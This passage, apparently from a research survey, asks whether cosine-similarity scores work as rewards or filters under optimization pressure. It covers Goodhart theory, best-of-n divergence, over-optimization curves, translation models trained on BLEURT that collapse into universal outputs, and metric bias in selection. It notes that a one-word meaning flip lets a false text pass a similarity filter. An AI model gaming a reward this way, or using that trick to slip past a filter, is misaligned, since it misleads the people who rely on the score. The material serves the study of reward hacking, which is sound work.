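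Many encoders do little better than chance with numbers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 encoders on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the number, here 20% and 5%. The encoders scored the right answer higher 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. They did best on numbers such as 0.8, at 62%, and no better than chance on four-digit numbers. *TabEmbed* (2026) tested a Qwen3 encoder with conditions such as revenue above 500. The encoder's similarity scores often had almost no correlation with whether a value met the condition.

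Several of these tests deliberately set wording against meaning, which makes encoders look worse than they are. Frias built a second test in which reversals and paraphrases shared equally many words with the original. The two best of nine encoder configurations gave the paraphrase the higher score about 79% to 90% of the time. The samples were small, with ten pairs of each kind per task, but the results suggest that good encoders represent the reversal and that differences in wording often outweigh it in the score.

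*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) reports a similar result for encoders that match images with text. Adding "not" moved a text's embedding by 31% of the vector's length, in a fairly consistent direction. Ranking images by this shift alone put images without the named object above images with it about 70% of the time. The embedding therefore contains information about negation, and the paper attributes the failure to how the similarity score uses it. This weakens the case that every possible score must fail in this way, but a system that uses plain cosine similarity still has the problem.

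### High-scoring images of the wrong thing

The clearest demonstrations of direct optimization come from images, where an optimizer can follow the gradient of the score. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2021) gave an early one in *FuseDream*, which used CLIP to guide an image generator. They first applied the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel slightly in whichever direction raises the CLIP score. The result looked almost identical to the original but scored much higher for the chosen text.

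They then limited the search to images that the generator could produce. Starting from a picture of a dog, they adjusted the generator's input to raise the score for "A photo of a cat". The score went up, but the picture still showed a dog, with slightly different colors. Using a generator trained on real images was therefore not enough to prevent the score from being gamed.

*FASTER* (Zhou, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for editing images to raise a chosen reward. In one test, the request was to add sunglasses to a face. Optimizing CLIPScore raised it from 0.223 to 0.356, but no sunglasses appeared. (These scores are plain cosines, without the usual factor of 2.5.) The researchers then added a term based on how the image generator's predictions differ between a description of the original and a description of the requested edit. This produced visible sunglasses but a CLIPScore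 of only 0.271, lower than the failed edit's score.

### The reply from moderate pressure

People who train on similarity scores can accept all of this and still doubt that it applies to them. The counting argument shows only that bad strings exist, and a short GRPO run scores only the strings the model samples. The image results depend on white-box gradients and on pixels, where thousands of changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the score. Text doesn't allow such invisible changes, because replacing even one token is visible and often makes the sentence ungrammatical.

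The image studies also contain evidence for this side. Liu and colleagues replaced the CLIP score with its average over randomly recolored, shifted, resized and partly covered copies of the image. The new score resisted the gradient attack, and optimizing it did turn the dog into a cat. When Zhou and colleagues optimized CLIPScore on 300 face edits, their method also scored best of seven methods on ImageReward, a learned model of human preferences that it had not optimized. It came second to last on another preference model, HPSv2, though the differences were small. The missing sunglasses were a failure, but one example doesn't show how common such failures are.

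The reply is weaker against small edits that change a sentence's meaning. Changing "withhold" to "administer" requires no gradients, keeps the sentence fluent and barely changes the score. Anyone who wants a false statement to pass as a match can start from a true one and change a word. Nobody is looking for such edits in a training run, but a cosine reward does little to discourage them when the model makes them by accident.

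Manheim and Garrabrant write that the importance of Goodhart effects depends on how much power goes into optimizing the proxy. They argue that the score and the goal must eventually diverge but don't estimate when, so a developer can't use their argument to judge whether one epoch of training is safe or how many queries an attacker would need.

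## The view that it depends on pressure and access

A third view holds that a similarity score's reliability depends mainly on how strongly it is optimized and what access the optimizer has to the scoring model. The same score may sort ordinary text well, still work when someone picks the best of a few outputs, and fail when a program searches token by token for the highest score. Calling a score reliable therefore means little without specifying both conditions. On this view, the successful training runs and the failed image edits are consistent, because the image optimizers followed gradients while the training runs only reinforced text that a model had sampled.

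### Five levels of pressure

| Level | What the optimizer does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring fixed text | Nothing, because the texts already exist | No access |
| Best of n | Samples n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score | n scores per prompt |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift | Makes a model more likely to write high-scoring outputs | Often hundreds of thousands of scores |
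| Token search by queries | Changes tokens in one text and keeps the changes that raise the score | Scores for texts of its choice |
| Token search by gradients | Uses the gradient to choose which tokens to change | The encoder's weights |

At the first three levels, a person or a language model writes every text, so it is usually readable. Token search can produce any string, unless the attacker adds a rule that keeps the text fluent.

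### Divergence as a measure of pressure

For best of n and reinforcement learning, researchers usually measure pressure by the KL divergence, the same quantity that GRPO penalizes. If the original model writes an output y with probability π₀(y) and the optimized system produces it with probability π(y), then

KL = Σ π(y) · log[π(y) / π₀(y)]

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A system that always produces a text which the original model wrote once in 1,000 attempts has moved by log 1,000, or 6.9 nats.

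For best of n, the divergence depends only on the number of samples:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula follows from ranking all of the model's possible outputs by score, with u as an output's position from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. A single random output is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so its density is 1. The best of n samples has position u only if the other n − 1 fall below it, so its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. This is also the ratio of the new probability to the old one. The divergence is the average log of this ratio, log n + (n − 1)·log u, for the best of n samples. Since log u averages −1/n for that sample, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

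Picking the best of 4 outputs moves the output distribution by 0.64 nats, the best of 100 by 3.6 and the best of 60,000 by 10. These figures come from a formula that assumes no two outputs tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is in general an upper bound on the divergence. For example, if a model always writes the same sentence, picking the best of many samples doesn't change its output distribution, so the divergence is zero.

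Token search can go much further. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ran 1,000 steps of a gradient-guided search for strings that a reward model would score highly. The best string they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under an ordinary language model, which means it would take about 10⁵⁸² samples from that model to produce it.

### What selection buys when errors are normal

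The simple model of regressional Goodhart, in which the score is quality plus an independent normal error, also gives the average quality of the candidate that best of n selects. If quality and error both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the score has a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, so the highest of 100 scores averages 2.51 × √2 ≈ 3.55. On average, half of that, about 1.77, is quality.

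The score overstates the winner's quality by a factor of two. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's worth. Selection still helps a great deal, since a random text has an average quality of 0 and selecting with a perfect score would raise that only to 2.51. More samples also help, but slowly. The highest-scoring text out of 10,000 has an average quality of 2.72.

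### What changes when errors have heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. If the error has a heavy tail and quality doesn't, a huge score usually comes from a huge error on a text of ordinary quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that if such an error is independent of quality, the average quality of accepted texts approaches that of unselected texts as the score threshold rises.

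A penalty for drifting from the original model doesn't prevent this. Suppose an error gives a reward 1,000 points above normal to an output that the original model writes once in a million times. Training that makes this output appear once in a hundred times raises the average reward by 10 points. The divergence from the original model is only about 0.08 nats, less than half that of picking the better of two samples, and the other 99% of outputs are no better than before.

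If the error instead has a light tail and is independent of quality, quality can rise without limit as the penalty weakens. Kwa and colleagues measured the reward distributions of two reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails.

### Whether this applies to a cosine

The heavy-tail theorem doesn't apply to a cosine, because a cosine can't exceed 1. Suppose typical outputs have a cosine of 0.6 with the reference and a once-in-a-million output has a cosine of 1. If the model produced that output 1% of the time, the average reward would rise by only 0.004. The model would have to produce it most of the time to gain much, and producing it every time would require a drift of 13.8 nats. A drift penalty is therefore useful against rare exploits of a cosine, and Kwa and colleagues suggest using bounded rewards to avoid the catastrophic case.

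Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives a general limit for bounded errors. If all errors lie in a range of width M, optimization can change the average error by at most

M · √(KL/2)

At 0.02 nats, this bound is a tenth of M. At 2 nats, which best-of-n sampling reaches with about 20 samples, the bound equals M and adds no information.

Boundedness gives even less protection under best of n, which picks the output with the highest score. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) points out that this method uses only the order of the scores. Rescaling a heavy-tailed score to fit between −1 and 1 therefore doesn't change which text is chosen. GRPO also removes much of the difference between bounded and unbounded rewards, because it divides by the spread of each group's scores. In a group of eight, no output can have an advantage above √7, or about 2.65,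 however extreme its raw score.

Experiments with PPO suggest that the shape of the bound also matters. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a two-billion-parameter model on a learned reward. After one epoch, another language model preferred its answers to the starting model's 0.1% of the time, adjusted for length. Clipping rewards to within one standard deviation of their running average did no better, at 0%. The figure was 70.8% when the reward was measured relative to a reference answer and rose quickly before leveling off. A plain cosine is bounded but doesn't level off, and in the Tibetan runs the reward rose in a straight line up to 1. The shape may matter less in those runs, since Fu and colleagues found a smaller benefit from their method under GRPO.

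The error in a similarity score may depend on the text's quality, which is a more serious problem than heavy tails. In an example from Kwa and colleagues without heavy tails, quality is standard normal, and the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 for texts of middling quality and zero for the rest. The highest scores then go to middling texts, because only those have errors, and strong selection brings average quality back to 0. Gui and colleagues show that if errors vary most among the worst texts, selection can do worse than a random choice. Adeola's false copies are close to this case, since they had the wrong meaning and scored near the maximum.

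Rare flaws are also hard to find by testing. If a flaw affects only the highest-scoring one in a million outputs, picking the best of 100 samples will select a flawed output about once in 10,000 tries. Picking the best of a million will select one more than half the time. Good results with 100 samples therefore can't show that a score is safe with a million, let alone against a search that leads directly to the flaw.

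### The over-optimization curves

The best-known attempt to predict where quality turns down is from 2022. For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, researchers at OpenAI used a reward model with six billion parameters as a substitute for human judges and called its scores "gold". They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it, and then optimized a language model against the imitations. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the imitation's score kept rising. Writing d for √KL, they fitted two formulas to the gold score R:

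- Best of n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the early gains and β describes how quickly errors reduce them. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the reinforcement learning curve at d = e^(α/β − 1). Larger imitation models had a smaller β in both cases, so their curves peaked at higher pressure. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. At least for a fixed setup, a developer can sometimes forecast how much pressure can be applied to a score before results get worse.

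Those experiments used GPT-3 models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, imitations of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 8,192 samples per prompt. They asked how the peak depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train the imitation, and found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

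√min(log M, KL)

Past a divergence of about log M, more optimization brings no further gain and may do harm. More data raises this limit very slowly. If the gain is proportional to √log M, increasing M from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the gain by only about 40%. The exact form is less certain, since log M without the square root fitted almost as well for the smallest imitation.

The downturn is less universal than the 2022 curves suggest. Khalaf and colleagues prove that under best of n and similar methods, true quality has at most one turning point as pressure grows. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found a rise and then a fall with ordinary best of n. But when Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of reward model and task, with 32 answers per prompt, the top-scoring eighth of answers was worse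 than average in only six, all in code generation. With one of those reward models, correctness peaked at two samples and had fallen 5.9 percentage points by 32. With three others, it fell from the second sample on.

All of these results concern reward models trained to predict preferences or correctness. They support the idea that the safe amount of pressure varies and can be measured, but they don't give values of α or β for cosine similarity. Developers can also retrain a reward model on the outputs that exploited it, which they can't do with an encoder whose weights are fixed, like the one in the Tibetan runs. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that repeated rounds of retraining narrow the gap between imitation and gold scores, with diminishing returns.

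### Objections from both sides

People who worry about attackers object that there is no useful way to measure an attacker's pressure on the score. Divergence compares two distributions of outputs, but an attacker may submit a single text. Query counts and computing time measure the attacker's effort, which is a poor guide to the result. For example, changing one word to reverse a text's meaning takes no search and can still get past a filter. Access is also hard to define, because an attack developed on a similar encoder may also work on the target.

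Even among training methods, divergence is a poor basis for comparison. In the 2022 experiments, reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best of n for the same improvement, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* advises against using it to compare the two.

A second objection is that a drift penalty limits how far a model moves but not the direction. Wahi gives a small example with three equally likely outputs, all worthless, where the score wrongly rewards one. One optimizer moves 0.28 nats away from the starting distribution and makes the rewarded output rarer. Another moves only 0.013 nats but makes that output more common, and has the larger error. By the same logic, a strict penalty can rule out good models. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports high-quality models that diverge widely from their starting point.

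Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, examine this for rewards that are either 0 or 1, as they would be if a cosine had to pass a threshold. If training starts from the reference model, a KL penalty of weight β keeps the divergence below (1 − p)/β, where p is the share of outputs accepted at the start. The share of wrong outputs that pass can then change by at most √(KL/2). With p = 0.5 and β = 0.1, however, the divergence can reach 5 nats, which gives a limit of 1.58 on that change. This guarantees nothing, since no share can change by more than 1. A heavier penalty would lower these limits, but in one setting of *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), raising the weight to 0.3 cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821, because it held the model to the starting model's mix of right and wrong accepted answers.

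Developers who already train on similarity scores complain instead that finding the point where quality starts to fall requires a trustworthy measure of quality, and they used a similarity score because they lacked a cheap one. They can get around this by having people rate a few hundred outputs at several stages of training, which costs much less than rating every output. Without such checks, the conditional view is too easy to defend, because its supporters can attribute any failure to too much pressure and any success to sufficiently low pressure.

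### Where the three views part

People who hold the three views would expect different answers to five questions:

| Question | Similarity is good enough | Any score fails under optimization | It depends on pressure and access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does training or selecting on the score make text worse? | Rarely, in runs of normal length | Yes, sooner or later | Only past a turning point that differs between setups |
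| How far can deliberate search push the score? | Not far without unrealistic access | Far enough to beat any encoder | Furthest with gradients, less far with queries or a substitute encoder |
| Can a threshold work as a filter? | Yes, once someone has calibrated it | No, because people will learn to evade it | Yes, for text that nobody has adapted to it |
| Would a better embedding space solve the problem? | It would make a usable score better | It would make errors rarer, and search would still find them | It would raise the pressure that the score can take |
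| Do defenses hold against an optimizer that knows them? | Simple rules cover the main failures | No, they only move the weak point | They hold if beating them costs more than it gains |

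## Does training or selecting on a similarity score degrade the text?

Machine translation has the most evidence on this question. Researchers have trained translation models on many metrics and used the same metrics to choose among outputs, and people rate competing systems each year for the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). Most of these metrics were trained on human ratings, though, so the results may not apply to cosine similarity.

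### Minimum risk training

Minimum risk training is an older method than GRPO for training a translation model on a metric. It starts from a model that can already translate. For each source sentence x with a reference y, the model produces a set of candidates S(x), and the metric gives each candidate ŷ a loss Δ(ŷ, y), such as one minus its score. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the expected loss

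R = Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ Σ_ŷ P̃(ŷ | x) · Δ(ŷ, y)

The inner sum runs over the candidates in S(x). P̃ is the model's probability for a candidate, divided by the total probability of all candidates in the set.

Suppose three candidates have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and losses of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.7. The expected loss is 0.20 + 0.06 + 0.14 = 0.40. If training moves 0.1 of probability from the third candidate to the second, the expected loss falls to 0.35. As with GRPO, the metric only has to supply scores, and the model learns only from texts it produced. Wieting and colleagues used this method in 2019 to train translation models on a similarity score.

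### Six metrics as training targets

In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) used minimum risk training to compare six metrics. They first trained ordinary models to translate German, Chinese and Finnish to and from English, then trained each model further on one metric at a time. For each source sentence, the model proposed 12 candidate translations by beam search, which keeps only the most probable partial translations at each step.

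BERTScore was the only cosine metric among the six. The others were BLEU, BLEURT, COMET, a learned metric similar to COMET called UniTE, and BARTScore, which uses the probability that BART, a language model, assigns to a text. For English to German, these were the changes at the point where the optimized metric peaked:

| Metric optimized | Training steps to its peak | Change in that metric | Change in BLEU | Change in COMET |
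|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| BERTScore | 100 | +0.69% | +0.70% | +4.61% |
| COMET | 550 | +13.38% | −14.79% | +13.38% |
| UniTE (reference only) | 400 | +19.11% | −31.69% | +2.66% |
| BLEURT | 5,750 | +14.96% | −100% | −435% |
| BARTScore | 1,950 | +92.15% | −100% | −574% |

(COMET can fall by more than 100% because its scores can be negative.)

For 36% of the 3,003 test sentences, the model trained on BLEURT produced a garbled German hotel review praising the location and the helpful staff instead of a translation. The text was identical for 689 sentences and differed by one capital letter for another 386. The review scores 0.87 on BLEURT when the reference is "123" and 0.90 when the reference is "a". Yan and colleagues call such a text a universal translation, because it scores well against any reference. BARTScore had universal translations too. In the German-to-English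 run, the most frequent output was the word "Mallorca!" repeated over and over.

Training on BLEURT also wrecked English-to-Chinese translation, where BLEU fell by 97%, and badly damaged English-to-Finnish, where BLEU fell by 51%. In the three directions into English, BLEU fell by only 1% to 7% and COMET rose. BLEURT scores peaked within 550 steps in those runs but kept rising for at least 1,400 steps in the three damaged models.

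Training on BERTScore caused no collapse in any of the six translation directions. BERTScore rose by between 0.12% and 0.88%, BLEU never fell by more than 2%, and COMET rose in five directions. This experiment is the most direct comparison available between a cosine metric and learned ones. Training on COMET or UniTE didn't cause collapse either, so learning from human ratings isn't enough to make a metric fail.

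### Why the cosine metric may have held

BERTScore's small gains may mean that it has few flaws a translation model can reach, or that the training was too weak to find them. The training used only 12 candidates from beam search, which are usually close variants of the translation the model already prefers. BERTScore stopped improving within 300 steps in every translation direction. However, 12 candidates were enough to ruin the model trained on BLEURT, so BERTScore is harder to exploit than BLEURT under the same conditions.

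There is also a geometric reason why plain cosine similarity has trouble producing a universal translation. Take n references with embeddings r₁, …, rₙ of length 1, and let u be the embedding, also of length 1, of a text that the model gives every time. The average score of that text is

(1/n) Σ u · rᵢ = u · μ ≤ ‖μ‖

where μ is the average of the reference embeddings. The squared length of μ equals the average cosine b over all pairs of references, so the repeated text can score at most √b on average. If unrelated references have an average cosine of 0.1, this limit is 0.32, well below the score of any decent translation. If the encoder crowds its embeddings so that b is 0.8, the limit rises to 0.89, and a universal output might then beat a poor translation. BLEURT has no comparable limit, because its final layer can produce a high number for any pair of texts.

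The limit is exact only for sentence embeddings, not for BERTScore's token matching, and it covers only outputs that ignore the source. A model could still learn to write a different wrong translation for each sentence, such as one with the wrong number or a missing "not".

Nobody rated the translations in this study, so the evidence that BERTScore training did no harm comes from other metrics, some of which are similar to BERTScore. BERTScore and BLEURT both build on BERT, and their scores had a correlation of at least 0.82. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't reveal a flaw that all the metrics share.

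### Two causes and two remedies

Yan and colleagues attribute the universal translations to the training data and to how some metrics work. The German-English data contains many hotel reviews with almost the same meaning, often about clean, comfortable rooms. A model trained on this data easily starts producing such sentences, and minimum risk training then reinforces them if the metric gives them high scores. BLEURT was trained partly on the same translation corpora, with many synthetic examples added, which may be why it scores hotel reviews too highly. The evidence for this explanation is mainly that the output resembles the reviews.

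BARTScore is based on a language model's probabilities, so it favors text that is easy to predict, such as one word repeated 20 times. Yan and colleagues found universal suffixes for a variant that measured how probable the reference was given the translation. A model could add these strings to a correct translation without lowering its score.

One remedy was to keep some of the ordinary translation loss:

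L = λ · L_risk + (1 − λ) · L_likelihood

The likelihood term rewards the model for giving each reference token a high probability. With λ at 0.4 or 0.6, BLEU and BERTScore stayed stable and the learned metrics rose. Stopping the pure BLEURT run before it collapsed gave larger gains on the learned metrics but lowered BLEU and BERTScore.

The other remedy was to train on two metrics together. Combining BLEURT with either BERTScore or COMET prevented the collapse, and the combination with COMET also raised the COMET and UniTE scores by about 14.5%. Yan and colleagues checked for repetition by computing the entropy of the outputs. Both combinations reached 11.55 bits, the value when all 3,003 outputs are different (log₂ 3,003). The model trained only on BLEURT scored 6.58 bits, equivalent to choosing at random from about 96 sentences. A combined score works when its parts have different flaws,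 so combining two encoders with similar training may help less.

### Lower BLEU without worse ratings

A fall in BLEU is weak evidence that a text got worse. In *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021) used BLEURT to train models that translate into English. For each source sentence, they took ten beam search candidates and trained the model to prefer the one with the highest BLEURT score to the one with the lowest. For Japanese to English, BLEURT rose from 0.154 to 0.202 and BLEU fell from 28.81 to 20.75.

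Shu and colleagues then asked crowd workers to compare translations from the new and the original models, with 50 sentences for each of three languages and three workers per sentence. For Japanese, the BLEURT-trained model won 26% of the comparisons on adequacy (whether the meaning is right) and lost 29%. It won slightly more than it lost on fluency and on coverage (whether anything is missing). Across all three languages, it won 23% and lost 17% on coverage, and was about even on adequacy and fluency. They also read 40 translations for which BLEURT had risen sharply and BLEU had fallen, and judged 25 better than before and 5 worse.

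The samples are small, and the workers compared the translations with a reference because few could read the source, but a collapse like the hotel reviews would have been obvious. The result fits the later study, in which BLEURT caused serious damage only in translation out of English. The drops in BLEU from training on COMET and UniTE may likewise reflect different wording more than worse translation.

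### Rewarding closeness to a whole collection

The clearest recent case of harm from an embedding reward comes from synthetic data. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DP-RFT*, wanted a language model to write texts resembling a private collection, such as medical records, without ever reading it. An encoder embeds each synthetic text d and every private text pᵢ, and the reward is the average similarity:

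R_sim = (1/n) Σ sim(d, pᵢ)

The owner of the collection can add random noise to this number, which mathematically guarantees that the reward reveals little about any single private text. The researchers used public datasets in place of private ones and trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO. They expected the model to game the similarity reward, so they gave a text no reward if GPT-4o rated it as a poor response to the prompt or if its length was too far from the one requested.

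They tested the effect of removing the check, using abstracts of medical papers and no privacy noise. To measure how useful the synthetic abstracts were, they trained two small language models on them and counted how often the models correctly predicted the next token of real abstracts.

| Generator | Average similarity to real abstracts | Accuracy of GPT-2 | Accuracy of BERT-small |
|---|---|---|---|
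| Before reinforcement learning | 0.44 | 33.04% | 16.88% |
| Similarity reward with the check | 0.47 | 38.31% | 17.46% |
| Similarity reward alone | 0.56 | 36.85% | 16.31% |

The pure similarity reward produced the highest similarity but less useful text than the combined reward. GPT-2 still learned more from these abstracts than from the untrained generator's, while BERT-small learned slightly less. Training seems to have pushed similarity past the point where it was most useful, rather than causing the text's quality to collapse.

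The similarity of 0.56 is suspicious because the real abstracts averaged only 0.54 with each other. The limit on universal translations explains how this can happen. With cosine similarity, R_sim is exactly the average u · μ, so the reward is highest for a text whose embedding points toward the center of the collection. The limit here is √0.54, or about 0.73. The reward does not encourage the model to cover the collection's variety, and producing the same central abstract every time would maximize it. The check may have helped because each prompt asks for a particular topic and length.

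A second embedding measure, the distance between the distributions of real and synthetic embeddings, also failed to reveal the problem. It was 0.46 with the check and 0.45 without it. In preliminary experiments, Xu and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty didn't solve the problem and instead discouraged the model from moving closer to the private texts. But in runs that kept the check, replacing an encoder of about half a billion parameters with one of seven billion raised BERT-small's accuracy from 16.93% to 18.51%.

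This reward differs from cosine similarity to one reference per prompt, which gives each output its own target. The result is therefore better evidence about rewarding closeness to a group of texts than about the Tibetan or Italian runs.

### Choosing among samples

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and use a metric to pick one of several outputs. If the metric needs a reference, the usual method is minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, which Heineman, Dou and Xu (2024), in *Improving Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding with Multi-Prompt*, apply to translation, text simplification and code. It works as follows:

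1. The model samples a set H of candidate outputs.
2. The metric u compares each candidate with the others, treating them as references.
3. The system returns the candidate with the highest average score:

ŷ = argmax_y (1/|H|) Σ_y′ u(y, y′)

The method assumes that a good output should agree with most of the others. If u is 1 when two answers match and 0 otherwise, the method is a majority vote. If u is the cosine similarity of two sentence embeddings, it selects the candidate closest to the average embedding of the set. An odd text with a misleading embedding is then unlikely to be selected, because its embedding would have to be close to all the others. But the method can still select an error that many candidates share, because it counts the shared error as agreement.

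Quality estimation metrics rate a translation using only the source text, without a reference translation. Choosing the candidate with the highest rating is ordinary best-of-n sampling.

### When the chosen text looks better than it is

A metric usually overrates outputs that were selected with it. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law, called metric bias in translation. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, measured it by sampling 128 translations of each source sentence from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. They compared the selected translations with those from greedy decoding, in which the model takes the most probable token at each step. Any rule that picks one of 128 samples can shift the output distribution by at most log 128, or 4.9 nats.

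The table shows average scores over 14 language pairs. MetricX and XCOMET are learned metrics, and YiSi compares word embeddings, so it is the closest to plain cosine similarity. Lower is better for MetricX and higher is better for the rest.

| How the translation was chosen | MetricX | XCOMET-XXL | COMET-22 | YiSi | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.58 | 82.3 | 85.2 | 84.3 | 26.4 |
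| MBR with MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 84.9 | 81.2 | 18.1 |
| MBR with YiSi | 1.57 | 82.6 | 85.6 | 85.0 | 26.1 |

Choosing translations by their MetricX scores cut errors by more than half as measured by MetricX, and the chosen translations also scored better on XCOMET. But human raters marked the errors in translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs, with a penalty for every error, and by their ratings choosing by a single metric was generally no better than greedy decoding. In four cases it was significantly worse, including MetricX for Chinese to English.

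In one Chinese source text, a seller has not yet shipped an item and can do so in the afternoon. Selecting by either MetricX or XCOMET produced the same translation, in which the sellers "don't have it in stock yet". The rater gave this translation 10 penalty points for accuracy and the greedy translation none. The wrong translation had the better MetricX score, 0.26 to 0.66. Across the study, selecting by one metric often made translations into or out of widely used languages more fluent, but it made translations less accurate for most language pairs. The researchers suggest that MetricX compares candidates only with one another, not with the source, so fluent but invented content can be selected if enough candidates contain it.

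Earlier studies found that people preferred MBR translations to greedy ones. Kovacs and colleagues think those gains came from better fluency and style, which current language models already have. If so, selecting by a single metric now improves translations less, and the metric's biases matter more.

Combining metrics worked better. The best method ranked the 128 candidates separately by each of several metrics, including word-overlap scores, and chose the one with the best average rank. Human raters gave its translations significantly fewer penalty points than those from greedy decoding. In the stock example, two other learned metrics gave the wrong translation low scores, so the combined ranking did not select it.

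Choosing translations by YiSi changed little on any metric, and training on BERTScore had also changed little. This is mild evidence that cosine metrics distort selection less, but nobody rated the translations that YiSi chose. YiSi's scores agreed with human ratings of other translations less well than MetricX's did for five of the six language pairs. A weak metric that picks something close to the greedy translation neither harms nor improves the text.

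### Why a second metric is not enough

Researchers often select with one metric and evaluate with another. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, show why this may fail. They call it metric interference when a metric, or a close relative of it, influences the outputs it later evaluates. The influence is direct when researchers use the metric to choose the output and indirect when the metric affects the model's weights, for example because they used it to filter the training data.

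In one English-to-Chinese experiment, a translation model generated 20 candidates, and minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding with COMET chose among them. The average COMET score rose from 87.22 to 88.38. A gain of more than one point normally means that people would prefer the higher-scoring system over 90% of the time. But BLEU fell from 44.46 to 40.21, and BLEURT fell slightly. The disagreement came from about a third of the translations, which scored higher on COMET but lower on a character-overlap metric. Because COMET and BLEURT share many biases, selecting with BLEURT also distorted COMET scores, though less strongly.

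Filtering the training data did much less harm. The researchers trained a small language model on 80,000 sentence pairs from a pool of 10 million. Selecting the pairs with a quality estimation metric instead of at random raised BLEU from 21.70 to 26.16 and improved the scores on every other metric. The gains were probably real, but the ranking of the filters was not reliable because each metric favored the model trained on its own selection. This supports using similarity filters like the one for the Qwen3 training data, at least on text that nobody wrote to pass them.

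The problem has already distorted a public competition, WMT 2024, where a system that used COMET for MBR decoding ranked first in every language pair by automatic metrics, but not by human ratings. Pombal and colleagues tried to correct for this by predicting COMET's scores from other metrics. The correction barely improved agreement with human rankings of the strongest systems, from 0.678 to 0.685 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

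WMT has since relied more on human evaluation. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned that their automatic ranking might favor systems that select outputs with a metric, and said that human evaluation would replace it. WMT (2026) then announced that people would evaluate every submitted system except obvious outliers, instead of first eliminating the weaker ones by automatic score.

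Researchers who select with metrics have also become more careful. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) reserves one metric for selection, reports five others, and adds human ratings for English to Japanese. The human ratings are the strongest of these safeguards because metrics share biases. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) selects by comparing candidates directly with each other in a round-robin vote. This method's choices agreed with human judgments much better than those of standard metric-based selection, so a better judge can recover some of the quality lost in selection.

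### What would settle the matter

None of these studies both trained a model for a long time on a plain cosine reward and had people rate its text along the way. Wieting and colleagues came closest in 2019, but they did not train on cosine alone. Yan and colleagues had no human raters, and BERTScore peaked too early to show what longer training would do.

In *CoRe*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to rewrite TikTok users' search queries, with a reward computed from the scores of the search engine's relevance model. In a pilot, the rewrites grew longer from week to week and more of them hit the length limit, while the reward kept improving. The researchers then added a penalty for length and for cut-off text. In a test on one week's data, the penalty reduced the share of rewrites that hit the limit from 82% to 38%, and the reward measures rose too.

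The system then retrained every week for five months and deployed 16 of 20 new versions. Three of the four rejected versions failed only on checks of length, truncation and similar properties, so testing the reward alone might have let them through. In live tests, users had to change their queries less often. Continued training on a relevance score can therefore work with regular checks, but this score came from a learned model rather than a plain cosine.

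A decisive experiment would train a competent model with GRPO, using cosine similarity to a reference text as the only reward. It would continue for many epochs past the usual stopping point and save regular checkpoints. A second run would add the usual rules for length and language, and a third would use BLEU as the reward, to separate the effects of cosine similarity from those of reinforcement learning in general. Repeating the runs with several encoders would show whether any decline depends on the encoder.

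People would then compare outputs from each saved model with those of the starting model, without knowing which was which. They would need to read the source and rate accuracy separately from fluency, since in the MBR study one often improved while the other got worse. With 50 comparisons, as in Shu and colleagues' study, the margin of error on a win rate near 50% is about 14 percentage points. With 400 it is about 5, which is small enough to detect a moderate decline. At 400 each, ten saved models would need 4,000 comparisons per run.

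If accuracy leveled off without later falling while cosine similarity kept rising, similarity would be a good enough target for ordinary training. If accuracy fell with every encoder, even with the extra rules, that would support the pessimistic view. If the decline started at very different points depending on the encoder and the starting model, developers would have to find the safe amount of training for each setup.

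## How far can deliberate search push the score?

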